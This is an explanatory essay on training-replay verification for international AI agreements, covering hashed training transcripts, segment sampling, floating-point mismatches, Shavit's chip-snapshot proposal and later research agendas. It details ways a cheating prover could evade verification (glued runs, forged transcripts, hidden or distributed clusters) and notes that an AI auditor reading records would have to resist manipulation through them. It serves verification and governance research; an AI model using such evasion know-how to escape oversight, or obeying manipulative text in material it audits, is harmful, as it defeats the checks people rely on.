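# Research agendas for making training-replay verification deployable

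## What training replay is and what it needs to work

Training replay is a method for checking a developer's account of how it trained an AI model. The developer keeps records of the training run, and somebody later uses them to re-run a few randomly chosen pieces and compare the results with those the developer declared. Most researchers who work on the method have in mind agreements between rival states. For example, the United States and China might each accept limits on the AI systems they build and want evidence that the other is complying. In this literature, the *prover* is the party that owns the computers and makes the claim, and the *verifier* is the party that checks it. A *declared run* is a training run that the prover has reported, with a claim about how it went.

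*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which several later proposals build on, lists rules that such an agreement might contain, including a limit on the computation used to train one model and a ban on certain kinds of training data. An inspector could not confirm compliance with either rule just by visiting a data center. Harmful and harmless training use the same chips and differ at most in code and data, which are also what a developer least wants to show a rival.

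### How developers train a large model

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, its *weights*, and a fixed sequence of arithmetic that uses them to predict how a text continues. Training starts from random weights and improves them in many small *gradient steps*. At each step, the computers run a batch of text through the model, measure how wrong its predictions are, and compute the *gradient*, which shows how to change each weight slightly to reduce the error. The *optimizer* then uses the gradient to calculate new weights for the next step. Adam, a common optimizer, also keeps running averages of earlier gradients. These averages are the *optimizer state*, and two runs with the same weights but different optimizer states will produce different weights at the next step.

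A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer state at one point in training. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) trained a small GPT-2-type model with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The steps between two neighbouring checkpoints form a *segment*, so their run had 18 segments. Developers save checkpoints anyway, but a checkpoint used for replay must contain everything the next step depends on. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for an outside firm to audit fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), that means the weights being trained, Adam's averages and step counters, the learning-rate schedule, the random-number generators' state and the position in the data.

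Large models have too many weights to fit in one chip's memory. According to Shavit, developers split the weights into shards, one per chip, and every shard changes after every gradient step. The chips therefore have to exchange results constantly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only uses of thousands of chips over several months, which fairly represents the runs an agreement would cover.

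### From commitment to comparison

Training replay checks a training run by repeating a sample of it, which costs less than repeating the whole run. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that routinely repeated whole runs would spend as much on computing as all the developers it audits combined. Sampling works only if the prover has committed to its account of the run before the sample is chosen.

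The prover keeps a *training transcript*, which contains everything a replay needs: code, data order, settings, random seeds and checkpoints. It gives the verifier only a *hash* of each record in the transcript, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the record changes. The verifier cannot reconstruct the model from these hashes, but they are the prover's *commitment* to the records. The prover cannot later swap a record for a more convenient one, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same hash. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking that a scientist really carried out a reported training run, arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. A program combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one short value remains that commits the scientist to every checkpoint. The scientist can later prove that a particular checkpoint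 belongs to the tree without revealing the others.

The verifier chooses which segments to replay only after the prover has committed to its records. A prover that knew the choice in advance could run those segments honestly and invent the rest. In *SciCheck*, the choice depends on randomness that does not yet exist when the scientist commits, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger. *ReplayAudit* also draws its segments after the records are sealed.

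For each chosen segment the prover supplies the records, and the replaying party first confirms that they match the hashes. It loads the checkpoint at the start of the segment, feeds in the recorded batches in the recorded order, and runs the steps. This produces a second version of the end weights. Write W for the declared end weights and W′ for the replayed ones. The segment passes if

‖W − W′‖ < ε

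where the bars stand for the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers and ε is the *tolerance*, the largest difference that still counts as a match. Choi and colleagues divide the distance by how far the weights moved during the segment, since a gap that means little after a big move may be suspicious after a small one. *Bit-exact replay* does without a tolerance: every bit has to agree, and comparing two hashes is enough.

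The segments also have to join up. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking the work of a paid training provider, the committed end state of each segment is the committed start state of the next, from the declared first checkpoint to the final model. If a provider substitutes weights from elsewhere, the change therefore has to occur within a segment, where replaying that segment would expose it.

A match shows only that the declared code and data lead from the start of the segment to its end, and a prover can exploit this. Baker and colleagues give the example of "training" code that overwrites the weights with values computed beforehand and hidden in the data, which would replay perfectly. The verifier needs separate checks on the code and the data to rule this out, but the checks proposed so far are heuristics without a proof behind them.

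### How many segments to replay

Suppose that a fraction p of the segments is false and the verifier draws n of them at random. One draw misses the false segments with probability 1 − p, and all n draws miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. Hence

P(detect) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The figures below come from *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's draft design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Cankaya gives them for random audits in general, but they also apply to segments.

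| Segments replayed | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.52% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.93% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.23% |
| 3,000 | about 100% | 95.03% |

The formula does not depend on the length of the run. Replaying 300 segments gives the same 95% for a run with 3,000 segments, where they are a tenth of the total, as for a run with 300,000, where they are a thousandth. This is the main reason to expect that replay could be affordable for the largest runs.

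The required probability of detection depends on the cheater. Shavit and Cankaya both assume a *covert adversary*, a prover that would gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Such a prover stays honest once the probability of detection, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, exceeds what it hopes to gain.

A weakness of the formula is that a prover may not need many false segments. It could secretly train a model on forbidden data, then declare an innocent run up to some point and attach the last part of the forbidden run to it. The final model would be the forbidden one, but only the segment containing the join would be false. If the run has 1,000 segments and the verifier replays 300 different ones, it has a 30% chance of including the join. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that random sampling would catch these "glue-ing" attacks, and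 they recommend also running tests that take little compute on every segment. One such test measures how far the weights move. When Choi and colleagues simulated the attack, the weights moved abnormally far in the glued segment, so a verifier would know to replay it. They concede that a modest amount of undeclared data in a handful of segments would still go undetected.

Cankaya's figures also assume that every check of a false item exposes it, which a generous tolerance would undermine. But a strict tolerance can cause *false alarms*, in which honest work fails the check, and the same formula gives their probability. If one honest segment in 1,000 fails, a verifier that replays 300 segments has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, and one that replays 3,000 has a 95% chance. An agreement would not survive long if each of these counted as a violation. But if the parties get used to dismissing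 mismatches as malfunctions, a cheater can use the same excuse. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical false alarms and to agree in advance how they will investigate a mismatch.

### Why an honest replay can differ from the original

Innocent mismatches arise mainly because computers round, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different answer. For example, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a standard format, keeps about seven significant decimal digits. Numbers near 100,000,000 lie 8 apart in this format, so the computer rounds 100,000,000 + 1 back to 100,000,000, and (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0. Reordering the same three numbers as (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Both answers are correct by the rules of the format.

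Training consists largely of sums. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication can be the sum of thousands of products. A chip adds these products in groups, many groups at once, and then combines the subtotals. The order of these additions is called the *reduction order*. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, traced what determines it on Nvidia's chips. The circuits fix the smallest groups, which differ between chip generations. On the A100, for example, one unit adds eight products at a time to a running total. Above that level, the order depends on software. A library picks a *kernel*, a small program for one operation such as a matrix multiplication, according to the shapes of the matrices. Changing the batch size changes the shapes, and a new version of the library may pick a different kernel for the same shapes.

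Cankaya repeated the same inputs while keeping the chip model, the software, the number format and the way of splitting the model over several chips fixed. Nearly all his runs agreed to the last bit, even on different physical cards. The exceptions came from kernels in which parallel groups add their subtotals to a shared total in whatever order they finish, and he found such kernels only for some models with weights compressed to integers. These results are encouraging for replay, but he tested *inference*, the use of a finished model, so they do not show that a months-long training run is as repeatable.

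Training is harder in at least one respect, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. A difference in the last digit of a few weights changes the next gradient slightly, which changes more weights, and so on. Shavit writes that two repetitions of the same training would "gradually diverge", though he does not measure how fast. Replaying by segments limits the problem somewhat, because every replay starts from the exact declared checkpoint and differences can build up only over one segment.

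Baker and colleagues see two ways to deal with the remaining variation. The prover can control its sources, possibly at considerable cost, or the verifier can study how large honest variation usually is and treat anything much larger as a warning. Variation below that threshold goes unexamined, so a covert adversary would try to keep the effects of its cheating below it.

### Declared runs only

Everything so far assumes that the prover has declared the run. If it trains a second model on chips that the verifier does not know about, every replay of the declared run will still succeed without revealing the second model. Shavit notes that if companies voluntarily published hashed transcripts, this would not prove that they had trained nothing else. Baker and colleagues base their whole analysis on the division between checking that declared uses of computing are accurate and ruling out undeclared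 uses, whether in known data centers or unreported ones. Even an accurate declaration may describe a forbidden run, so someone still has to compare the transcript with the rules.

Replay can help detect hidden work in known data centers if inspectors combine it with records of what the chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which a data center's operator keeps a register of this work and a verifier checks the entries, partly by re-running them. The operator then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. An operator could try to fill the register with work that never took place. For example, Baker and colleagues mention that it could claim to have run a job more times than it did. Replay alone would not detect this, because the job replays correctly each time. Replay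 does not help with unreported data centers. For those, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards, because few companies make them and a secret building may be hard to find.

Even within these limits, a working system needs several things that the basic procedure assumes. Developers must keep *records* complete enough to restart any segment of a very large run. The computers need *exact arithmetic*, or at least a record of the order in which the original chips added their numbers. Where exact arithmetic isn't possible, the parties need *tolerances* that separate honest segments from false ones. They need *a secure place to replay*, with enough suitable hardware to repeat a segment, where the prover's weights and data cannot leak and neither side has to trust the other's machines. They also need *field trials*, because Baker and colleagues judge that states could get around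 the technical methods until those methods have had much more development and hostile testing.

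## Shavit's 2023 proposal: chip snapshots and replayed segments

In March 2023 Shavit, a researcher at Harvard University, proposed a system that starts from the chips, so it would also help expose undeclared runs. An inspector picks one of the prover's AI chips at random, finds traces of the weights it held in recent weeks, and asks the prover to explain them. The prover can do this only by providing the transcript of the run that produced those weights, and replay then tests whether the transcript is true. Shavit offered this as a high-level design with a list of unsolved problems, and expected others to change it.

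### Chips, records and the chip supply

A chip's *firmware*, the low-level software its manufacturer supplies, would pause the chip at random moments, copy the shard of weights in its memory to storage the prover controls, and hash the copy. It would keep the hash in a part of the chip that no other program can write to, or sign it and send it to a server the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because a prover that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

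A shard works as a fingerprint because it depends on everything that has happened in the run so far. It contains millions or billions of numbers, so an unrelated run has practically no chance of producing the same shard. The logged hash commits the prover to that shard.

The scheme fails if the prover can install firmware that doesn't log. The chips would therefore accept only firmware with the manufacturer's signature, and the manufacturer would sign only versions that log. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. Shavit does not expect signatures to stop a state that has the chips in its own buildings. He relies on inspectors to notice the physical damage that most hardware attacks cause.

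The developer must keep transcripts that explain the snapshots. Every logged shard needs a matching transcript, even if it comes from a small run, because a shard alone does not show how long its run lasted. The checkpoints take up the most storage, and each may require terabytes.

Finally, a random sample of chips is of little use unless the verifier knows which chips exist. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Shavit proposes that a group of governments count the chips at these factories, track each one to its buyer, and record it in a shared directory. The last holder would be responsible for any chips that disappear on the way. Owners would have to report any chips they resell or break.

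### One inspection

After the verifier draws a serial number from the directory, an inspector goes to the data center, or the prover removes the storage drives and ships the server to a neutral site. The inspector checks the serial number to confirm that the prover has not secretly sold the chip, then looks for signs of tampering and reads the logged hashes. The prover should already have reported each of these hashes with a hashed transcript.

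The verifier now chooses segments of the transcript to replay on a *trusted cluster*, a small set of computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The verifier supplies the hashes, and the prover supplies the code, data and checkpoints. The cluster confirms that these match the hashes, replays the segment that leads to the snapshot, and compares the relevant slice of the resulting weights with the shard that the chip logged. The prover has to supply the shard itself because comparing hashes would not show a near match. The cluster reports only a pass or a failure, and a failure leads to an investigation.

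In an ordinary replay, the prover supplies the weights at both ends of the segment. In Shavit's proposal, a chip has logged a snapshot of part of the end weights, so an invented run has to end at weights that the chip held.

Once the transcript passes verification, the same cluster can check whether it complies with the agreed rules, for example by measuring the final model's score on a benchmark or searching a sample of the training data for forbidden material.

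### How many chips to inspect

Shavit calculates the number of inspections from the size of the run the verifier wants to catch, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Let H be the agreed limit in FLOP, *a* the FLOP one chip performs in a day, T the length of the run in days, and C the number of chips the prover owns. The run needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a randomly drawn chip took part in it with probability at least H/(aTC).

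The chip must also have logged a snapshot. If snapshots come at random at an average of f per day, a chip logs at least one in an inspection period of T_m days with probability 1 − e^(−f·T_m). One inspection therefore finds evidence with probability

q = (H / aTC) · (1 − e^(−f·T_m))

and to detect the run with probability p, the verifier must inspect at least

s = [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] · (T_m / T)

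chips in each period. This is the earlier formula for sampling segments, solved for the number of draws and spread over the length of the run.

One of his examples is a hypothetical 280-billion-weight model trained with the recipe of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which takes 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. He assumes that the prover owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing 10^15 FLOP per second. The run would occupy 314 of them, or 0.314%, for a year. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average and inspections take place every 30 days, 95% of the chips in the run log at least one snapshot per period. The probability that a randomly chosen chip has logged a snapshot from the run is therefore q = 0.00314 × 0.95 = 0.00298. A 90% chance of detection requires inspecting 771 chips over the year (log(0.1)/log(1 − 0.00298)), or about 64 per period.

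A prover gains almost nothing by stretching out the run, because a slower run uses fewer chips but gives the verifier more chances to find one. If the prover used 3,819 chips for 30 days instead, the verifier would need 758 inspections a year under the formula.

The 90% figure applies only to runs that continue to at least 2H. A snapshot taken before a run passes H can't prove that the run exceeded H, since the prover could have stopped training at that point. To get the same assurance at H, a verifier must use H/2 in the formula, which roughly doubles the number of inspections. The calculation also assumes that training uses every chip at full capacity. Real runs don't, so they need more chips and are easier to find than the calculation implies.

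Several owners could also pool a few chips each. Shavit therefore proposes sampling the world's chips as if they all had one owner. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he calculates that this would require 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the work would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

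### Proof-of-learning and the deliberate cheat

The replay step comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which was unrelated to treaties. It proposed a way for a model's owner to prove that it had done the training, for example in a dispute with a thief who had copied the final weights. The owner saves a checkpoint every k steps and records which data went into each batch. The thief has the final weights, and perhaps the data, but not the intermediate checkpoints or the batch records.

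The verifier first runs a statistical test of whether the initial weights look random. Otherwise, a thief could claim the stolen model's weights were its random starting point and add a little training. Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints. For each pass through the data, it replays the intervals with the largest movements and accepts them if the results match the checkpoints within a tolerance.

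Jia and colleagues check the largest movements first because of a forgery they tested, which is much like the "glue-ing" attack. The thief briefly trains a new model from random weights, briefly trains the stolen model further, and presents the two records as one, with a single jump between them. In their experiments each pass through the data had 390 steps, so a verifier that replayed one random step per pass would have had only a 1 in 390 chance of finding the jump. Replaying only the largest step in each pass would have caught it, because the jump was much larger than any genuine step. But they admit that a thief who knows how many steps the verifier will replay could include enough large, genuine steps that the verifier replays those instead of the jump.

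They also measured how quickly honest repetitions of a training run diverge. They trained two image classifiers for 78,000 steps each, then repeated the training with the same initial weights and the same batches in the same order. They expressed each gap between original and copy as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating a single step produced a gap of 0.001. Repeating the smaller model's whole run produced a gap of 0.955, so hardware and software noise alone made the copy differ from the original almost as much as an unrelated model would. Settings that force repeatable operations reduced this gap to 0.569, but they required much more computation and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. They brought no such improvement for the larger model. These results are a strong reason to replay short segments instead of whole runs, though results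 from small image classifiers are weak evidence of how much a large language model would drift.

The method's security depends on a conjecture that working backwards from the final weights takes at least as much computation as training. By the time Shavit wrote, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) and other work had presented forgeries that pass the original checks.

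A state that breaks an agreement is also a harder opponent than a thief, who lacks the true training record and wants to spend less than the training cost. The state did the training, so it can use the true record as raw material for a false one, and it may be willing to pay for the training twice to hide the violation. Shavit therefore defines a stricter requirement, *Proof-of-Training-Transcript*. The verifier must accept a true transcript with high probability and finish its check within a time J. A forger must need at least a time F to produce a transcript with substantially different data or settings that passes with probability above 1 − δ₂. The parties choose δ₂, and they would have to make 1 − δ₂ small, because otherwise a protocol could meet the definition even if forgers succeeded half the time. The aim is a protocol with a small J and an F so large that cheating isn't worthwhile.

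He has no protocol that provably achieves this, but he suggests several ways to make forgery harder. The prover could commit to its data and settings when training starts, with the chip logging the hash. A cheating prover would then have to commit to a false account before it knew which weights that account must explain. Each run could also be required to start from random weights that a known program generates from a short seed, which would stop a prover from declaring one long run as several short ones. The verifier can keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a cheating prover never knows all the tests its forgery must pass.

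### What the paper leaves open

Shavit mentions open problems throughout the paper. The table sorts the main ones by what they concern.

| Concerns | Open problem | Partial answer in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The firmware has to find the weights, and different programs store them in different places | Log the program too and work out the location later |
| Chips | The firmware cannot reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate models | Exempt some chips and press owners to enrol more over time |
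| Chips | A chipmaker might help its own government to disable the logging | Publish the design of the security hardware |
| Chips | Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features | Wait for newer chips to make them unimportant |
| Records | No known protocol provably detects forged transcripts at a reasonable cost | Early commitments and secret tests |
| Records | In some training, the data do not exist when the run starts | None |
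| Records | Owners must produce transcripts even for tiny runs | None, but a proof that a chip served only in a short run would help |
| Arithmetic | Honest repetitions differ, so the parties need a tolerance | Short segments and a trusted cluster for each type of chip |
| Institutions | Rivals must build and maintain a cluster that both trust | A neutral operator or joint supervision |
| Institutions | Governments must count chips and keep the directory accurate | An international consortium |
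| Institutions | Nobody can reliably predict which technical limits will prevent which dangerous abilities | None |

The second row limits the guarantee considerably. As long as some chips are exempt, the system shows only that no forbidden training took place on the chips the prover let the verifier monitor.

Arithmetic gets only one row because Shavit mostly assumes that a small tolerance can absorb noise. Measurements by Jia and colleagues suggest that this depends heavily on segment length, and Shavit does not work out a length or a tolerance for a large model.

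Later authors took up parts of the proposal separately. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, include chip activity logs among the things inspectors would examine, and suggest refitting or phasing out older chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that weight logging on chips is one to five years away and Proof-of-Training-Transcript one to three. They also treat the chip logs as extra security beyond a data center's own register of its work, so replay could go ahead without new firmware. Baker and colleagues think that built-in chip features could eventually give the clearest view of what the chips do, but that external devices may suit existing hardware better. By April 2026 the hard parts were still unfinished. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, counts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of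 20 mechanisms, although treaties would need it most.

### Assumptions that have aged

Shavit warned that the design depends on the most dangerous models coming from very large training runs, and on those runs needing specialized data-center chips. Developers have since found ways to avoid both requirements.

Developers can now improve a finished model's answers by giving it more computation for each question, for instance to reason at length or make many attempts. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), this might let a model trained below a legal limit match models above it, although many of the techniques stop helping after a certain point. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a growing view that limits on training computation are still useful as a first filter but are not enough on their own. An agreement could lower the limit in response, but the verifier would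 then have to carry out more inspections. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP and the other numbers as in the worked example, the formula gives about 7,640 inspections a year instead of 771.

Early commitment to the training data has also become less useful. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives, so much of its training data is generated during the run. Shavit set this aside as a special case and did not see how to extend early commitments to it. Reinforcement learning is now an important part of how developers build their strongest models, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) called it the dominant way of getting models to make use of extra computation when they answer.

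Large runs may not need large clusters either. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes how newer algorithms let distant groups of chips train one model while exchanging little data. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer that hides its hardware at small sites, each with no more computing power than 16 H100s, linked by ordinary internet connections. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need 34 sites and about $31 million of hardware, roughly three times the cost of doing it in one place. The resulting model would be only about as good as a well-proportioned model trained on a single cluster with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. The simulation extrapolates from smaller experiments, so the larger figures are less certain.

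These results are more damaging to rules that register only large clusters than to Shavit's design, because his directory would list every data-center chip regardless of location. But chips already in circulation are a problem for his design too. Rahman finds that the evader's best choice is often Nvidia's A100, an older chip that is cheap and plentiful, and no such directory tracked A100s when they were sold. Shavit expected older chips to matter less as newer ones overtook them, but distributed training keeps them useful for longer.

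It would also complicate the snapshots. In the DiLoCo family of algorithms, which Rahman models, each site trains its own copy of the weights for a number of steps before the sites average their changes. A snapshot taken between two averagings would match only one site's copy, so the developer would need records that let an inspector replay the training at every site.

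## What the research agendas of 2024 to 2026 list as unfinished

Shavit's open problems all belong to one design. Later authors mostly started from the agreement and asked what a verifier would need to know, so their lists cover topics from chip smuggling to whistleblowers, with replay as one item among dozens. Scher and Thiergart published a long list in November 2024, with an estimate of how long each item would take. Baker and colleagues followed in 2025 with a list of research problems and an account of how the pieces fit together. Also in 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, asked more broadly which kinds of AI agreement states could verify at all, either now or after several years of work.

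### The part of the job that replay covers

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four subgoals. The verifier has to confirm that:

- the prover has declared its uses of AI chips accurately, so the declared models and outputs really came from the declared code and data (subgoal 1.A);
- the declared uses comply with the rules (1.B);
- nobody has used the declared chips for large amounts of undeclared work (2.A);
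- the prover has no large collection of undeclared chips (2.B).

This scheme is adapted from one the IAEA uses. If all four statements are true, the prover has not broken the rules on a large scale. Replay helps with only subgoal 1.A, and subgoal 1.B needs further tests like those Shavit would run on the trusted cluster.

A prover that wants to cheat will pick the subgoal where it runs the least risk, so the whole system is about as good as its weakest part. Suppose replay would expose 95% of false declarations but inspectors would find only 20% of hidden clusters. The prover would build a hidden cluster, and improving replay to 99% would make no difference. Baker and colleagues add that a prover could spread a violation over several subgoals, doing part of the forbidden work on declared chips and part on hidden ones to stay below the limit for each. They suggest setting a stricter limit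 for each subgoal, such as half the overall one.

They then describe six *layers*. Each layer is a set of similar mechanisms that could achieve all four subgoals if fully developed. One is security features built into AI chips. Two rely on external devices, one using network taps that copy the data chips exchange and the other using analog sensors that measure things like power use. The last three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

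Replay should be used together with analog sensors such as power meters. A power meter can help to show whether chips did undeclared work, which replay can't, but it can't show that the declared run is genuine. Network taps could in principle do both, because a verifier could compare the recorded traffic with the traffic that the declared work should have produced. However, capturing all the traffic between chips would mean redesigning proprietary networking hardware, some of which shares a package with the AI chips. Taps further from the chips capture less of the traffic, and Baker and colleagues think these might work better as a supplement to replay than as a guarantee on their own.

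Scher and Thiergart mainly want replay for *compute accounting*, their name for checking an operator's register of chip activity against its total chip time. They point out that the totals are hard to compare because chips often repeat operations during training rather than store the results, which saves memory. An operator might therefore declare a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest operator could claim the same overhead, skip the repetition, and use the other 5 × 10^24 FLOP for something else.

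Replay would not catch this, since repeating an operation doesn't change the weights. Baker and colleagues would instead compare the chips' speed and power use with those of an efficient version of the declared work. This requires a good model of how fast the work should have run on that cluster, which they list as an unsolved problem.

Scher and Thiergart see other uses for replay. After checking a training run, a verifier could confirm that the developer later tests or deploys the same model by comparing its hash with the hash of the run's final weights. They also mention signed audit trails for this purpose, citing earlier work in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 survey by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues. Replay could also help confirm that a developer trained its model to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to help anyone break a treaty, or that it removed dangerous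 knowledge from the model. They expect replay to stay relevant if developers move away from today's language models, although the details would change. They are less confident that methods relying on the different hardware demands of training and inference would stay relevant.

### How ready the parts are

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of each mechanism and estimate how long it would take to design and deploy. A rating of *high* means they know of no major technological obstacle. *Medium* means the mechanism needs some invention, which fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. The estimates assume a political effort comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the numbers.

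The table sets these ratings beside the corresponding items in Baker and colleagues, whose summary of open problems has no dates.

| Prerequisite | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the run | High, under 1 year | Named: declarations of weights, data, code and intermediate results, and safe storage for them |
| Exact arithmetic | Not in their entry on replay | Named: control of the variation between repetitions |
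| Tolerances | Not in their entry on replay | Named: study of how much honest repetitions vary |
| The replay procedure | Medium, 1–5 years | Named: can test subgoal 1.A once tests for forgery exist |
| Protection against forged transcripts | Medium, 1–3 years | Open problem: tests for code and data designed to fool a replay |
| A secure place to replay | Medium, 1–6 years | Open problem: small clusters that both sides can secure |
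| Logging of weights on chips | Medium, 1–5 years | Named: chips that log traces of their work, once their security is much better |
| Accounting for the remaining chip time | Medium, under 1 year | Open problem: models of how fast declared work should run |
| Sensors in data centers | High, 1–3 years | Open problem: suitable devices, existing or new |
| Field trials | Named as future work, without a date | Open problem: pilot programs and hostile testing |

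The rows depend on one another. Replay needs a secure data center, which could take up to six years, so a working system can't be ready before then. Elsewhere, Scher and Thiergart estimate that replay will take two years or more to develop, which makes the one-year end of their range look too low. On forged transcripts, they think it may be impossible to establish that a given transcript is the only feasible explanation of the weights, in which case no amount of development would produce the proof Shavit wanted.

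Scher and Thiergart also list work that governments must start early because more money later would not speed it up much, including the secure data center. Most of the difficulty is in trusting the hardware. Any company that designs or makes the chips or memory could have built in a hidden weakness that a state's intelligence service might know how to use. Open-source processors offer some precedent for hardware that outsiders can examine, but they are far slower than AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think the problem might take years of joint work, but that several layers of ordinary security might be enough even with chips that nobody fully trusts.

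Baker and colleagues discuss the related problem of whose chips the replay should use. The type of chip that the prover used is the most likely to reproduce the original results, but if the prover's side designed or made it, a hidden function could corrupt the test. They suggest having the prover convert its code so that the verifier can also run it on hardware from a source it trusts. If the program is deterministic, meaning that it always gives identical results, both types of chip must agree exactly, so any change made by the hidden function would cause a mismatch. Otherwise the results will agree only approximately, and the difference could conceal tampering.

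Exact arithmetic would reduce false alarms and also make untrusted hardware easier to check. A verifier could instead imitate the prover's chip on other hardware, but one interviewed expert estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as much computation. Imitating one hour of the chip's work would then be equivalent to running that chip for more than a year, so this is practical only for very small samples.

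Neither group estimates the cost of replay, but Baker and colleagues give some idea of what the alternatives cost. If the security features built into existing chips proved inadequate, replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External devices avoid that expense, but monitoring every chip closely would take millions of them. A less precise system might need only one sensor per server rack. Replay needs only a few modest clusters, but it still depends on the sensors or some other method to rule out undeclared work, so we can infer little about the cost of a whole system from the low cost of replay.

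Harack and colleagues reach a similar time scale from more pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will quickly increase what a given number of chips can do. They also suppose that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which treaties may have to cover. Under these conditions, they judge that states could not verify rules about data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

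One scheme they consider workable requires special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and a "mutually verified" data center that can process confidential material without revealing it. The mutually verified data center closely resembles the secure place in the table. I don't read much into the agreement on timing, because both estimates count from when governments commit, and nobody knows when that will be.

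### Access to the code

Replay requires a secure data center because the prover must give access to its code and the accompanying records, which contain a model's design and weights. Scher and Thiergart regard access to code as the major disadvantage of keeping and checking a register of chip activity. They write that in some of the futures in which states would want verification, this information would be among the most sensitive a government has, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons.

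The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so the comparison is less discouraging than it sounds. Baker and colleagues cite this precedent to argue that states might also declare their data center locations. They consider weights and algorithms more sensitive than locations because whoever obtains them benefits directly. A rival can run a stolen model but can't get a missile just by learning where a base is.

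Both groups' main answer is a closed facility like Shavit's trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues divide control of the facility between the verifier and the prover. The verifier supplies, secures and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The prover controls the outer room. It monitors outgoing messages, blocks radio emissions (possibly by enclosing the whole room in metal), supervises the operators, and checks that nobody leaves with a storage device. Bribery could still defeat these measures, but the prover already accepts that risk in its own data centers.

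Limiting the output protects the weights well. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, so a thousand verdicts carry at most 125 bytes, while the 280-billion-weight model in Shavit's example would take up 560 billion bytes at two bytes per weight. Ideas are harder to protect, because a thousand well-chosen questions could reveal a lot about how a developer designs and trains its models. The prover could ask to see the tests beforehand and reject any that go beyond the agreement, but Baker and colleagues point out that this would make it easier for the prover to prepare a violation that passes the tests.

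Scher and Thiergart accept that a facility of this kind could keep the prover's secrets in principle, but they doubt it would be easy in practice, so they spend much of their effort on methods that need less access to code. The method they develop furthest relies on the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange gradients, while chips that answer questions in text send and receive very little data. An operator could, for example, arrange its chips in pods of 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to everything else. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code.

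They rate this as highly feasible within one to two years, and think it may be among the most effective options if states need verification soon. But the limits might prevent permitted uses that move more data, such as generating video. A more serious problem is that distributed training could eventually let the pods take part in a large run despite the limits. Harack and colleagues include that possibility in their assumptions.

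Another option is to let inspectors see the code briefly. While a data center runs an approved job, inspectors check the code to confirm what the job is and record its power use and network traffic. Later they compare new readings with the originals and ask to see the code again only if the readings differ. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible in less than two years, though they don't know how much the readings for one kind of job would vary. Inspectors would still learn secrets, but they could live at the site with restricted contact with home, and if AI development moves fast, much of what they know might be out of date within months or a couple of years.

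These substitutes suit an agreement that bans large training runs, but they are much weaker if the agreement permits a run and restricts its data or methods. Limits on connections don't show what data a permitted model was trained on, and Scher and Thiergart expect power use and traffic to look much the same whatever the data are about. A person or a machine has to examine the confidential records to check such restrictions.

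Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides, rather than a person, could read the records and report only its conclusion. They estimate that this would take one to four years to develop. The system would have to be capable enough for the work, still trustworthy, and able to resist manipulation through the records, which the prover writes. That last condition seems to me harder to meet than their estimate suggests.

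### No agreed point at which the work is done

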